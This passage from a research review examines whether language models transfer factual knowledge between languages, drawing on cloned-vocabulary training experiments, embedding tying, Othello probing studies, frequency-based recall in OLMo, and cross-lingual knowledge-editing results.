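Suppose that α is 0.40, β<sub>A</sub> is 0.0005 and β<sub>B</sub> is 0.0001. A fact that the model read 1,000 times in A and never in B has a predicted accuracy of 0.40 + 0.50 = 90%. If the model instead read it 1,000 times in B and never in A, the predicted accuracy is 0.40 + 0.10 = 50%, the same as for 200 exposures in A. The score is 20%, which means that five exposures in B raise the predicted accuracy as much as one in A. Gaber and colleagues calculate the score in both directions and report the average.

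The division is meant to separate transfer from general ability. A better model learns more from every exposure, whichever copy it is trained on, so its raw accuracy in A on facts from B may rise even if the relative value of those exposures stays the same.

For the two copies of English, the score was effectively zero in both models, at −2.6% in the smaller one and −1.5% in the larger one. Small errors in β<sub>B</sub> can make the score slightly negative when the true value is near zero, so these results don't show that reading a fact in one copy made the model worse at it in the other. Real language pairs also scored low in the smaller model, at 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian.

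Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on the same ordinary text in both copies, so that only the invented facts differed. The score was −0.1%. The model still treated the two sets of tokens as unrelated, even though it had been trained on every ordinary document in both.

If Li and colleagues correctly inferred that alignment emerges by itself as models grow, larger models should help. Gaber and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because Li and colleagues reported raw accuracy, but scoring can't be the whole explanation. With ordinary training, Li and colleagues' smallest model could only guess at facts taught in English, while their largest did much better, and that improvement over guessing would also show up in a ratio. The studies also used different languages and divided the training text differently, and the division may matter a good deal.

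### Similar geometry without shared facts

The embeddings of the two copies were clearly related. Gaber and colleagues compared them in four ways, using only the tokens that would have appeared at least 1,000 times in each copy during training, about 36,000 of the 65,536.

**Matched cosine** is the average cosine similarity between each token and its twin in the other copy. It measures alignment directly.

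**Linear CKA** (centred kernel alignment) measures overall geometry by comparing the similarities between all pairs of tokens within one copy with the corresponding similarities in the other. It is high if pairs of tokens that are similar in one copy are also similar in the other. It ignores where the tokens of one copy lie relative to those of the other.

**Mutual nearest neighbours** compares the local geometry of the two copies. It takes the ten tokens closest to "celery" in one copy and counts how many of their counterparts are among the ten closest to "celery" in the other.

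**Mapped cosine** tests whether a single linear transformation could align the copies. The researchers estimated the transformation from 80% of the tokens, applied it to the other 20%, and measured matched cosine on those.

All four measures run from 0 for random pairing to 1 for identical spaces.

| Training | Matched cosine | Linear CKA | Mutual neighbours | Mapped cosine | Equivalence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
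| Separate tokens, 360 million parameters | 0.012 | 0.682 | 0.654 | 0.560 | −2.6% |
| Separate tokens, 7 billion parameters | 0.013 | 0.611 | 0.819 | 0.506 | −1.5% |
| Code-switching, 360 million | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.740 | 0.755 | 71.8% |
| Identical starting embeddings, 360 million | 0.939 | 0.957 | 0.854 | 0.960 | 78.6% |

In the models with separate tokens, three of the four measures show substantial similarity. The fourth, matched cosine, is near zero, and so is the score. The model has learned separately in each copy that "celery" is close to "carrot", but it has put the two groups of vegetable words in unrelated parts of the embedding space.

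This would explain how a fact can fail to transfer from one copy to the other. The second copy's tokens for "Arqous" probably produce hidden states unlike the first copy's, so the parameters that lead from "Arqous" to "celery" hardly respond to those states.

The shared geometry doesn't depend on training the copies together. The two halves of one model's embeddings were about as similar in structure as the embeddings of two separately trained models of the same size. The similarity seems to come from English text itself, since any model trained on it has much the same relationships to learn.

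### Starting close, and staying tied

In the last two rows of the table, matching tokens do lie close together. For the code-switching model, Gaber and colleagues replaced words with their twins in 60% of the ordinary documents, but never in the texts about the invented facts. Matched cosine rose to 0.691 and the score to 71.8%, though the same treatment barely helped English and Arabic. Code-switching also changes more than the embeddings, since the model learns to predict text in which both copies appear together.

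Gaber and colleagues ran a cleaner test by giving each token and its twin the same starting embedding and then letting training change the two independently. The score was 78.6%, or 84.6% when the two copies also had the same ordinary text. By the end of training the twins had drifted apart only slightly, to a matched cosine of 0.939, but an exposure had lost about a fifth of its value.

This experiment supports the case for aligned embeddings more than it undermines it, because most of the benefit of training on a fact transferred between tokens that shared no parameters. But it doesn't show that the embeddings alone caused the transfer. Li and colleagues point out that cloned tokens with identical embeddings also produce identical hidden states at every layer, so the model began training with the two copies aligned throughout the network and had to learn to treat them differently.

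Tying is stronger because the shared numbers can't diverge. The table shows the score for different fractions of each embedding and the results for a second set of invented facts, described below.

| Share of each embedding tied | Numbers left separate | Score, made-up names | Score, common human names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 960 | −2.6% | −8.3% |
| 20% | 768 | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 480 | 82.7% | 57.9% |
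| 90% | 96 | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 99.0% | 101.6% |
| 0%, but identical at the start | 960 | 78.6% | 59.4% |

The score rises steeply between 20% and 50% tying. With half of each embedding tied, a fact's value transfers between languages about as well as when the embeddings start out identical, even though the other half starts out unrelated. Gaber and colleagues don't report matched cosine for the tied models. If the separate halves stayed unrelated and were about as long as the shared halves, it would be around 0.5, well below the 0.939 of the model with identical starts. That would suggest that transfer depends less on how close the embeddings are than on whether training updates the same numbers for both languages. But training may have pulled the separate halves together, which would make the cosine higher.

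The smaller model uses the same embedding, a list of numbers, to read a token and to calculate how probable the token is as the next one. So when Gaber and colleagues tied "celery" in the two copies, they tied how the model writes the word as well as how it reads it.

### Sharing a few very common tokens

Real languages with a common alphabet share some tokens but not others. Gaber and colleagues imitated this by giving the two copies of English the same token for some words and separate tokens for the rest.

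| Share of text that the common tokens make up | Share of vocabulary in common | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 0.1% | −1.3% |
| 29.0% | 0.5% | 43.1% |
| 47.0% | 8%, a less frequent set | 51.7% |
| 50.1% | 2% | 59.9% |
| 69.1% | 8%, the most frequent tokens | 66.9% |
| 88.5% | 32% | 77.2% |
| 96.1% | 64% | 89.0% |

Sharing 2% of the vocabulary, about 1,300 tokens that make up half of all running text, gave a score of 59.9%. Of two different sets of 8%, the one that covered more of the text scored higher. A set of 8% that covered 47% of the text scored lower than the 2% that covered 50%. The score seems to depend on how much of the text the shared tokens cover rather than how many of them there are.

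Sharing words such as "the" and "of" probably helps a model recall where Arqous comes from indirectly, since few of the tokens that state the fact are likely to be among the most common in English. The shared words probably give "celery" the same surroundings in both copies, so the model learns similar embeddings for the two versions of the word. This is also the old explanation for why multilingual BERT worked. Wu and colleagues found that encoders could transfer a task without shared tokens, but transferring facts seems to require more help.

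The shared tokens also have to mean the same thing in both copies. In another run, both copies used the same 65,536 token numbers, but the researchers shuffled the numbers in the second copy, so the number for "celery" in one might stand for "Tuesday" in the other. The score was −2.6%, the same as when the copies shared no tokens.

### How far to trust the figures

Each figure comes from a single training run. At the larger size, one run took at least 12,000 hours of processor time, so repeating them all would have taken a great deal of computing. Gaber and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from their choice of facts by repeatedly resampling the facts and recalculating the scores. The gap between nearly complete tying and identical starts was 20.4 points, with a 95% interval from 12.8 to 28.6, so a lucky selection of facts is unlikely to explain it. The interval doesn't cover variation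 between training runs. However, the score rises fairly smoothly as tying increases, which is some reassurance because each row comes from an independent run.

The facts are also very simple. Each connects one name to one attribute, so a model could learn them all without combining any two. To check that strange names hadn't caused the results, Gaber and colleagues made a second set of 2,048 facts about people with common first and last names. The pattern was much the same, but identical starts gave only 59.4%. These scores are noisier because accuracy on this set started at about 60% for facts the model had never read and levelled off at about 87%, which left less room to measure learning.

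A bigger problem is that the score assumes a straight line, while accuracy actually rises quickly and then flattens. Gaber and colleagues also tried a formula with the right shape:

$$\text{acc}_A = a \log(N_A + \lambda N_B + 1) + b$$

In this formula, one exposure in B counts as λ exposures in A, and the score is 100 × λ. It fits much better than the straight line. For the model with identical starts, it explains 89% of the variation in accuracy between facts, compared with 55%, and gives a score of 45.1% instead of 78.6%. The score is 87.7% with 99.9% of each embedding tied, and still close to zero with separate tokens. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because *a*, *b* and λ can partly compensate for one another, which makes λ hard to estimate.

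The two estimates for identical starts conflict less than they seem to. If the curved formula is correct and λ is 0.451, fitting a straight line to the study's 16 groups would give a score of about 74%, not far from the reported 78.6%. The line gives a higher figure because accuracy levels off as exposures increase. Even if 1,000 exposures in B are worth only 451 in A, they teach the model most of what 1,000 exposures in A would. On this reading, one exposure in the other copy is worth a little under half of one in the same copy, and the difference matters most for facts that the model reads only a few times.

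### An even split may be the hardest case

The two copies of English had equal shares of the training data, whereas real training data is usually mostly English. Schäfer and colleagues varied the split between two such copies in a model with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They measured how well the model predicted text and did not test facts. With equal shares, it predicted each copy slightly worse than a model trained only on that copy's half of the text. The embeddings of matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, which agrees with what Gaber and colleagues found.

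When one copy instead made up 90% of the text, the model predicted the rarer copy as well as a single-language model trained on twice as much of it, and the cosine similarity of matching tokens rose to 0.28. Schäfer and colleagues also compared the parameter changes that matching sentences would cause. The cosine similarity between these changes was 0.07 with equal shares and 0.53 with the 90–10 split. With that split, learning from one copy had begun to change the parameters in ways that also suited the other.

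The number of languages also mattered. A model trained on ten clones in equal shares did better on each one than a model trained on that clone's text alone. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a model with limited room for ten separate languages has to share more between them.

There are two reasons to doubt that an uneven split would raise the equivalence score, even in large models, where Schäfer and colleagues found a stronger effect. Li and colleagues' clone had only 1% as much text as English, and recall of facts in it was still close to guessing. When Schäfer and colleagues repeated their experiment with English and French, the rarer language often benefited, but they found no evidence that the uneven split had aligned the two languages' hidden states.

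The ability to predict text may transfer more easily than facts. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) also gave cloned tokens identical starting embeddings, and their model learned to predict text as efficiently as one with a single vocabulary. That is a better result than the 78.6% for facts.

### Board games in several languages

Gaber and colleagues measured embeddings, not hidden states. Someone who thinks aligned hidden states are enough could reply that the two copies of English probably weren't aligned at the deeper layers either, so the experiment didn't test that idea. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) tested it with a board game.

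Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Hua and colleagues wrote each game as a list of moves and trained small models to predict a legal next move. They invented several "languages" for writing the same games. An atomic language uses one token per move, and a split language uses one to three. A compositional language uses one token for the column and one for the row. The board is the same in every language, much as the capital of Canada is the same in English and Greek.

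To measure alignment, they trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is on each square from the model's hidden state. They trained it on games in one language and tested it on games in another. If the model represents the board the same way in both languages, the probe should work equally well in both. Probes tested in the language they were trained on had an accuracy of about 0.97.

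They also varied the number of anchor tokens, the tokens for moves that both languages write the same way. The table gives the probe's accuracy in the language it wasn't trained on.

| Pair of languages | No anchors | 1 anchor | 2 anchors | 4 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and atomic | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Atomic and split | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Atomic and compositional | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

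Without anchors, the probe did no better than one tested in its own language on the model's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them (0.54). With four anchors, the hidden states were almost perfectly aligned. Two languages with no tokens in common also became aligned if each shared a few tokens with a third language.

Hua and colleagues then tested whether what a model learned in one language would carry over to another. They first trained models on games that all began with the same three moves, so that the models would be poor at other openings. Next, they trained the models further on games with all kinds of openings, but in only one language. If aligned hidden states are enough for learning to carry over, the models should have improved in the other language too.

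With eight anchors, the hidden states were well aligned, but the model got worse at choosing legal moves in one language as it trained in the other.

Learning did transfer between languages with a unified output space, in which the model still reads games in two languages but always predicts the next move in a single common set of tokens. The probe's accuracy for two atomic languages was around 0.90, lower than with four anchors, yet training in one language now improved the other by the same amount. The benefit was somewhat weaker with split and compositional languages. Models trained on four languages behaved in the same way.

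A plausible explanation is that the model must first recognize the board and then turn it into a move token. When each language has its own output tokens, further training in one language adjusts how the model produces moves in that language, but may not do the same for the other. Answering a factual question has a similar last step. LLaMA2 seemed to find "Ottawa" in its middle layers but still wrote "Toronto" in Chinese. In the smaller cloned-English model, tying embeddings unified part of the output as well as the input.

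The comparison with facts has limits. The skill that failed to transfer between languages was playing a game, learned in a second round of training, and the models had fewer than 180 tokens per language. Hua and colleagues also counted as aligned some tests with split and compositional languages in which the probe read the board almost perfectly but with black and white reversed. The information is present in these cases, but a layer that used it without correcting the reversal would produce the wrong moves. This is closer to similar geometry than to true alignment. Reversal can't explain the result for pairs of atomic languages, where the paper reports no reversals and learning still didn't transfer.

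A unified output space is also hard to imagine for real languages, because the next word of a Greek sentence usually lacks the obvious language-neutral token that an Othello move has.

### Better-aligned hidden states in real languages

In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) found a similar gap in models of real languages. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, either on one language or on English paired with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They kept the vocabulary at about 64,000 tokens but built it from text in 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. A vocabulary that covers fewer languages has more room for each, so it splits Arabic words into fewer pieces.

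Alignment here is the share of sentences that are closer to their own translation than to any other sentence, in both directions. Vocabularies with more room for each language raised this share considerably in the first nine of the 16 layers. For English and German, the share first reached 90% at layer 13 with the 419-language vocabulary and at layer 10 with the two-language one.

This made almost no difference to transfer, which von Rad and colleagues defined as how much better a model predicts text in a language when its training also includes English. On average, adding English made prediction in the other language 0.2% to 0.7% worse, whichever vocabulary they used.

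But predicting text depends mostly on grammar and common words, and a separate test on facts had a different result. For each fact that a model answered correctly in both English and another language, such as Arabic, the researchers found the 100 neurons (single units inside the layers) that contributed most to the English answer. They switched these off while asking the question in Arabic, and compared the damage with that from switching off the neurons that contributed most to the Arabic answer, after subtracting the damage that neurons for an unrelated fact would do. A ratio of 1 would mean that the English neurons mattered as much as the Arabic ones. For Arabic, the ratio was 0.10 with the 419-language vocabulary and 0.33 with the two-language one. For French it rose from 0.34 to 0.56, and for Chinese it hardly changed.

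Better-aligned models shared more of the machinery for recalling facts, at least in some languages. Some of the increase in sharing came from the models being better in general, but roughly half to two thirds of it remained when von Rad and colleagues controlled for that. The test doesn't show whether any fact transferred between languages, because a model could have been trained on the same fact in both languages and stored it in overlapping places. The study also has only one run per model.

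Measures of similarity have proved unreliable for other tasks too. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) studied encoders that label parts of speech and classify sentences. They found that the alignment of a model's embeddings didn't reliably indicate whether trying to align its languages would help or harm its performance.

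### The same words with different hidden states

Even when embeddings match, the hidden states a model builds from them may differ. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) showed this in *Double Trouble* by comparing English across models. To test whether a second language changes how a model represents English concepts, they trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German.

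Separately trained models don't share a set of directions, so the researchers first fitted a rotation that lined up 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 other concepts on 50 contrasts, such as red and white. For each contrast, they measured how far a concept such as "wedding dress" lay along the direction from one word to the other in each model. To allow for chance, they subtracted the disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting values.

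The remaining disagreement averaged 0.014 in the token embeddings and 0.386 in the hidden states. In the hidden states, it was largest in the middle layers, where Wang and colleagues placed the common "concept space". Fitting the rotation directly to the hidden states gave the same 0.386, so the gap didn't arise from using a rotation meant for embeddings. The gap was smaller, but still present, when both models had been trained on the same amount of English.

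The size of the gap depends on the measure. Vectors with larger magnitudes produce larger disagreements, and hidden states may simply have larger magnitudes than embeddings. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the peak in the middle layers remained when they scaled every hidden state to the same magnitude. But when they compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours instead, the order reversed, with extra disagreement of 0.029 for embeddings and 0.015 for hidden states. The second language seems to have moved concepts along particular contrasts while leaving most of them among the same neighbours.

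This is only indirect evidence about facts in two languages. The models being compared have different layers, so they can process the same embedding differently. But a bilingual model uses the same layers for both languages, so identical embeddings in identical contexts must produce identical hidden states. Because translations differ in word order and surrounding words, their hidden states could still diverge, but Mukherjee and colleagues didn't measure that. They also didn't test what the models write, so we don't know whether a model that places wedding dresses nearer to red would answer any question differently.

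## The case that distant languages rely on facts repeated in the training data

If similar embeddings don't transfer facts from English to Greek, a model's correct answers in Greek probably come from Greek text. On this view, the model learns that Ottawa is the capital of Canada separately from English and Greek text, and its answers agree because the texts do. Languages with a common alphabet are a partial exception, because they share tokens.

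If this view is right, a model should recall a fact in Greek mainly when Greek text states it often, however well the model knows it in English. If someone changes what the model has learned about the fact in English, its Greek answer should stay the same. The model should also rarely know a fact in a language whose training text never states it, unless the answer is easy to guess.

Few researchers hold the view in a pure form. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, conclude that a model learns facts mainly through repetition in each language, and that transfer from English adds a limited number, mostly in certain kinds of question. (Liu and Wang also worked on the name-matching tests, but this is a different study.)

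### Recall during pretraining

Researchers need a model's training text to compare what the model knows with the text it was trained on. They also need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to see when it learned each fact. Few developers release both. Liu and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Its developers published about 120 suitable checkpoints and the training text, a mostly English collection called Dolma. Liu and colleagues tested each checkpoint on 1,197 facts from KLAR in 12 languages and seven scripts. The last checkpoint they tested came after 400,000 training steps and about 1.7 trillion tokens.

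Liu and colleagues estimated a fact's frequency in a language by counting the documents in Dolma that contain the names of both its subject and its object in that language. For the capital of France in Chinese, they counted documents containing the Chinese names of both France and Paris. French and English spell both names the same way, so the two languages get one combined count. When they repeated the analysis without facts whose names are spelled identically in another of the 12 languages, the results hardly changed.

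The count is only a rough guide to how often the text states a fact. A report on a football match in Paris may mention France without saying that Paris is its capital. A search for the dictionary form of a name could also miss some mentions, because Russian, for example, changes the ending of "Paris" in the phrase "in Paris".

OLMo's accuracy in English reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and barely rose afterwards. In Arabic, Greek, Japanese and Korean, it levelled off much lower, within roughly the first 5% of training. OLMo then trained on more than a trillion further tokens, most of them English, but its accuracy in Arabic improved little, and at the end of training it answered only 210 of the 1,197 questions correctly in that language. Accuracy kept rising in Catalan, French, Spanish and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet.

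When OLMo got a fact right in another language, it almost always got it right in English too. That isn't strong evidence of transfer, since the few facts it knew in Greek were probably easy ones. Liu and colleagues used the same consistency measure as the name-matching tests. Because OLMo's accuracy was 17% in Greek and 80% in English, its consistency between the two can't exceed about 0.21. Consistency with English therefore rose and fell with accuracy in the other language and added little information beyond it.

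### How well frequency predicts recall

At the last checkpoint, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability that OLMo recalled it. The correlation was weak after 10,000 steps but had reached 0.95 by 30,000. Within each language, OLMo was also more likely to recall the more frequent facts.

The correlation of 0.93 overstates how well frequency predicts whether OLMo recalls a particular fact. OLMo either recalls a fact or doesn't, so a probability of recall has to be an average over many facts of similar frequency, which hides the variation among them. The correlation also pools all 12 languages. Most of the facts appear often in Dolma in English and rarely in Greek, so anything else that makes OLMo worse at Greek would strengthen the correlation.

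Liu and colleagues also tried to predict whether OLMo would recall each fact. For each language, they chose the number of documents that best separated recalled facts from the rest, and predicted that OLMo would recall every fact at or above that threshold. The rule was right for 60% to 84% of facts, depending on the language, which they describe as much better than random guessing. But when OLMo gets over 80% of Arabic questions wrong, predicting that it will always be wrong is also right over 80% of the time. The table compares the rule with the better of two fixed predictions, "always recalled" and "never recalled". The percentages are calculated from the error counts Liu and colleagues give for the facts left after they removed identical spellings.

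| Language | Threshold (documents) | Frequency rule correct | Fixed prediction correct | OLMo's right answers that fall below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3,485 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 209 of 210 |
| Greek | 483 | 83.5% | 83.4% | 190 of 194 |
| Korean | 402 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 238 of 239 |
| Chinese | 502 | 74.6% | 73.7% | 296 of 313 |
| Russian | 201 | 70.2% | 69.0% | 319 of 336 |
| Turkish | 3,068 | 63.6% | 62.5% | 369 of 396 |
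| Spanish | 5 | 58.5% | 53.3% | 106 of 497 |
| English | 108 | 82.2% | 81.7% | 7 of 747 |

Knowing a fact's frequency hardly improves the prediction in any of these languages except Spanish. In the languages with other scripts, this is mainly because so few facts are frequent. Liu and colleagues report near-perfect recall of Russian facts that appear in more than 1,000 documents, but only 21 of the Russian facts counted here appear in at least 201.

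The results are consistent with the view that distant languages rely on facts repeated in the training data, but they are a weak test of it. Dolma, OLMo's training data, rarely contains these facts in Greek, and OLMo rarely recalls them in Greek. A better test would use a model whose training data includes many facts that appear often in Greek and many others that almost never do.

### Frequency and fame

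Even a perfect correlation between a fact's frequency in Greek text and OLMo's recall of it in Greek would not show which language's text OLMo learned it from. Facts that Greek documents mention often tend to be famous, so English documents mention them often too. If OLMo had learned every fact from English text and only the best-known ones carried over to Greek, Greek frequency would still predict Greek recall.

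One way to separate the two sources is to predict Greek recall from the Greek and English counts together, as Gaber and colleagues did for their two copies of English. Liu and colleagues counted each fact in every language but don't report this analysis.

The quality of the text may also matter. A frequent fact is more likely to be stated plainly somewhere, such as in the opening of an encyclopedia article, and a model may learn more from one clear statement than from ten passing mentions. The Greek text in a collection made mainly for English may also contain many fragments and lists. If so, OLMo might recall facts poorly in Greek partly because its Greek text is hard to learn from, regardless of how many documents there are.

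Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they would have had to change the training text to establish a cause. Oji and colleagues made such a change by deleting text about particular subjects from a Persian training set.

### The rarely stated facts that OLMo recalled

The last column of the table does not fit this view well, because nearly all of OLMo's right answers in Arabic, Greek and Korean are about facts that the frequency rule predicted it would miss. Liu and colleagues attribute these answers to transfer from English.

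Most of these facts belong to relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on or which religion a person follows. In languages with non-Latin scripts, some concern musical instruments and manufacturers. Languages in the Latin alphabet benefited across more relations, including citizenship, where country names often look alike (Bulgaria is "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish). Recall of birthplaces was close to zero in Arabic.

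Liu and colleagues found evidence of transfer by comparing OLMo's hidden states for each question with those for the same question in English. The cosine similarity was higher for the infrequent facts that OLMo recalled than for those it didn't. The exception was Ukrainian, where the gap was small, perhaps because Ukrainian benefits more from Russian than from English. In the languages with non-Latin scripts, none of the answers OLMo recalled for infrequent facts had the same spelling as in English, so it wasn't just copying English spellings.

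Some of the facts below the threshold may not have needed to transfer, because a fact can appear in 3,000 Arabic documents and still fall below it. In Gaber and colleagues' much shorter training runs, about 1,000 exposures were enough for a model to learn an invented fact, so 3,000 documents could well be enough for OLMo to learn a fact from Arabic alone.

OLMo may also have guessed some continents correctly, since a model that recognizes a name as African can give the right continent without having learned anything else about the place. Liu and colleagues also limited OLMo's answers to ten tokens. A tokenizer built mainly for English probably splits Greek and Arabic words into many tokens, so some long names may not have fit. This would favour continents over birthplaces and make OLMo's knowledge in these languages look poorer than it is.

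The evidence from hidden states is also weaker than it looks. Each relation has its own question wording, and the recalled facts come disproportionately from a few relations, so the gap in similarity may partly reflect the wording. Much of the recall also came before the gap. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, OLMo recalled over 60% of these facts within 20,000 steps, but a clear gap appeared only after about 50,000. The similarity of the facts it didn't recall kept rising, but its recall of them did not improve. This agrees with the experiments in which better-aligned models failed to transfer what they had learned.

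Still, some real transfer probably remains. OLMo seems unlikely to guess which company made a product, and guessing and miscounting seem unlikely to explain all of the few hundred right answers in each language. But it could still be true that most facts don't transfer between distant languages.

### Tracing answers back to Wikipedia

In an earlier study, *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) looked directly for facts that a model could state correctly in a language whose training text didn't contain them. They used multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. The model is small and old by current standards, but because it was trained only on Wikipedia, the researchers knew which text to search for the facts. They tested it in 53 languages with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The Beatles play ___ music."

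They proposed three patterns:

- **Independent:** the model uses different neurons for the same fact in different languages.
- **Shared:** it uses similar neurons in each language, and the text in each language contains the fact.
- **Transferred:** it uses similar neurons, but the text in one of the languages lacks the fact, so the model presumably learned it from another.

The researchers identified the neurons involved in each fact by finding the 50 whose activity differed most from their average for other facts of the same kind. They then compared these sets between languages. For the city where William Pitt the Younger worked, English and German produced similar patterns, and so did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each other. The average overlap across languages (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) was 0.24, or about 19 of the 50. For English and Chinese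 it was 0.21. The languages with high overlap didn't form clear geographical groups, and the researchers concluded that sharing depends largely on the individual fact. When English and Chinese did share neurons, the reason was often a common token, such as "Google" in a question about who developed a product.

Zhao and colleagues don't say what proportion of facts followed each pattern. Overlap is a matter of degree, so any split between independent and shared facts would depend on the cutoff. They do count the right answers with no traceable source, meaning that no passage in that language's Wikipedia contained both names. In a shorter version of their paper, published in 2025, these made up 6% of right answers in English, 32% in Chinese, 62% in Albanian and 76% in Afrikaans.

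Many of the untraceable answers were easy to guess. On average across languages, 26% shared a word or part of a word with the question, as in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega". Another 22% could be inferred from a name, such as the native language of someone called Go Hyeon-jeong. The remaining 52%, such as the network that first broadcast the television series *Crime & Punishment*, had no such clue, and Zhao and colleagues consider these the likely cases of transfer.

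However, that last group must also contain facts that the search missed. In English, it includes 352 of the 412 untraceable answers, and the model is unlikely to have learned many of those from smaller Wikipedias. The search can miss a fact when an article calls its subject "she" in the sentence that gives her birthplace, uses a shorter form of her name, or adds a grammatical ending to it, as is common in Albanian. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as a way to explore transfer, not a precise measure of it. For Afrikaans, 264 of 676 untraceable answers had no obvious clue, or roughly 30% of all right answers in the language. That is best read as an upper limit on transfer. Afrikaans is also closely related to Dutch and uses the same alphabet, so even a high rate there would be weak evidence about distant languages.

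The study also suggests that not every difference in accuracy reflects a difference in knowledge. Across languages, accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of tokens in the answers (−0.81) than with the amount of Wikipedia text (about 0.5). Multilingual BERT scored 16.9% in Italian and 1.3% in Japanese, but it scored 15.3% in both languages when the answer was a single token. Only 126 of the Japanese answers were that short, compared with 1,675 of the Italian ones.

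### Changing a fact in one language

The editing experiments by Ifergan and colleagues test more directly whether a model stores a fact once or twice. They work as follows:

1. The researchers find facts that a model knows in one language, say that Alan Turing was born in London, and pick 500 of them.
2. For each fact, they choose a false answer of the same kind at random, such as Leipzig.
3. They change the model's parameters so that it gives the false answer to that question in that language, and drop the cases where this fails.
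4. They ask the edited model the same question in each of 13 languages, in three different wordings.
5. They count how often the false answer appears in each language.

They also asked the edited models about unrelated facts, to check that the edits hadn't damaged the models' other knowledge. On average, the models still answered over 70% of these questions correctly.

Two of the three editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat the model's middle layers like a lookup table. The hidden state for "Alan Turing" goes in, and information that leads to "London" comes out. ROME changes one layer so that the same input leads to "Leipzig", while changing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. The third method trains the model further on the false sentence.

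The table gives some of the results for Mistral, a mainly English model, with MEMIT.

| Language of the edit → other language | Facts known in the first language that are also right in the second | Edits that spread to the second language | Edits that hold for rewordings in the first language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish → English | 71% | 66% | 68% |
| Russian → English | 70% | 31% | 51% |
| Russian → Ukrainian | 41% | 45% | 51% |
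| Chinese → English | 44% | 2% | 38% |
| Japanese → English | 48% | 1% | 50% |
| Hebrew → Arabic | 75% | 3% | 23% |

Spanish edits spread to English almost as often as to other Spanish wordings. Japanese edits almost never spread to English, although Mistral also answered correctly in English for nearly half of the facts it got right in Japanese. The difference between agreement and sharing is clearest in the two Russian rows, where Mistral's answers agreed more often with its English answers than with its Ukrainian ones, but edits spread more often to Ukrainian than to English.

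On average, all four models answered a factual question correctly in more languages than an edit affected. Mistral gave the correct answer in 2.77 languages, but an edit changed the answer in only 1.96, including the language of the edit. For BLOOM, the figures were 2.57 and 1.53. BLOOM also had some surprising links between languages with different scripts. For example, 28% of edits made in Italian also changed the answer in Hindi.

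If a model had learned the same facts separately in each language, we would expect high agreement and little sharing. But the high agreement could also come from easy questions. Mistral knew only 4% of the facts in Hebrew and 9% in Arabic, so the 75% applies to a small set of facts that may be famous or easy to guess. Guessing can also inflate the sharing figures. Edits spread most often for relations with few possible answers, where an edited model may sometimes give the chosen false answer by accident. The country a tourist attraction is in accounted for 28% of the facts that spread, while city of birth accounted for under 1%.

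### Why an edit might not spread

An edit made in one language may not carry over even to other wordings in that language. When Ifergan and colleagues trained BLOOM further on false English sentences, 99% of the edits worked for the original wording, but only 6% carried over to other English wordings. We therefore can't learn much about whether English and Arabic share facts by testing such edits in Arabic.

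MEMIT's edits are broader, and the last column of the table gives a baseline for them. Hebrew edits reached Arabic 3% of the time, but they held for other Hebrew wordings only 23% of the time, so narrow edits explain part of the failure. Japanese edits held for half of the Japanese rewordings but reached English only 1% of the time, which narrow edits don't explain.

A harder objection to answer is that edits may fail to spread between languages because the model doesn't match a subject's names in those languages early enough. ROME and MEMIT change how the edited layers respond to a particular hidden state. If the Japanese name for Turing produces a different hidden state from the English one, an edit made in Japanese won't affect an English question, even if both names lead to the same information in a later layer that the edit didn't touch. Ifergan and colleagues accept that by concentrating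 on the middle layers they may have overlooked connections elsewhere in the model. This objection is close to what supporters of aligned representations would say.

Later work has the same ambiguity. In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) edited 1,000 facts at a time, many about Chinese history, literature and society. They wrote the facts in Chinese first because sets translated from English contain many names that are obscure in Chinese. After they edited Llama 3 in Chinese with MEMIT, it scored 63% on the new facts in Chinese and 20% in English. After edits in English, it scored 75% in English and 44% in Chinese.

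The 20% and 44% probably don't show partial spread, because the score gives credit for each matching token. After edits with another method, which seems to have barely changed the model, the scores were still about 42% in Chinese and 20% in English, whichever language the researchers edited. So the MEMIT edits had almost no effect on the language that wasn't edited.

Editing both languages together gave 63% in Chinese and 73% in English, about the same as editing each one alone. The Chinese and English edits also changed the hidden states in directions nearly at right angles. Hu and colleagues infer that the model stores its knowledge of the two languages in separate subspaces. But they also call the failure of edits to spread between languages a fundamental property of the editing mechanism. If that is right, the failure is weaker evidence of how the model stored the facts before editing.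 *MLaKE*, another set of editing tests in several languages, also found poor transfer and attributed it to separate parameters for each language.

Editing can therefore show that a model's answers in two languages depend on different parameters, at least in the layers the edit changed. These studies don't show that the model learned the facts from text in both languages, because none of them checked the training text for the facts they edited.

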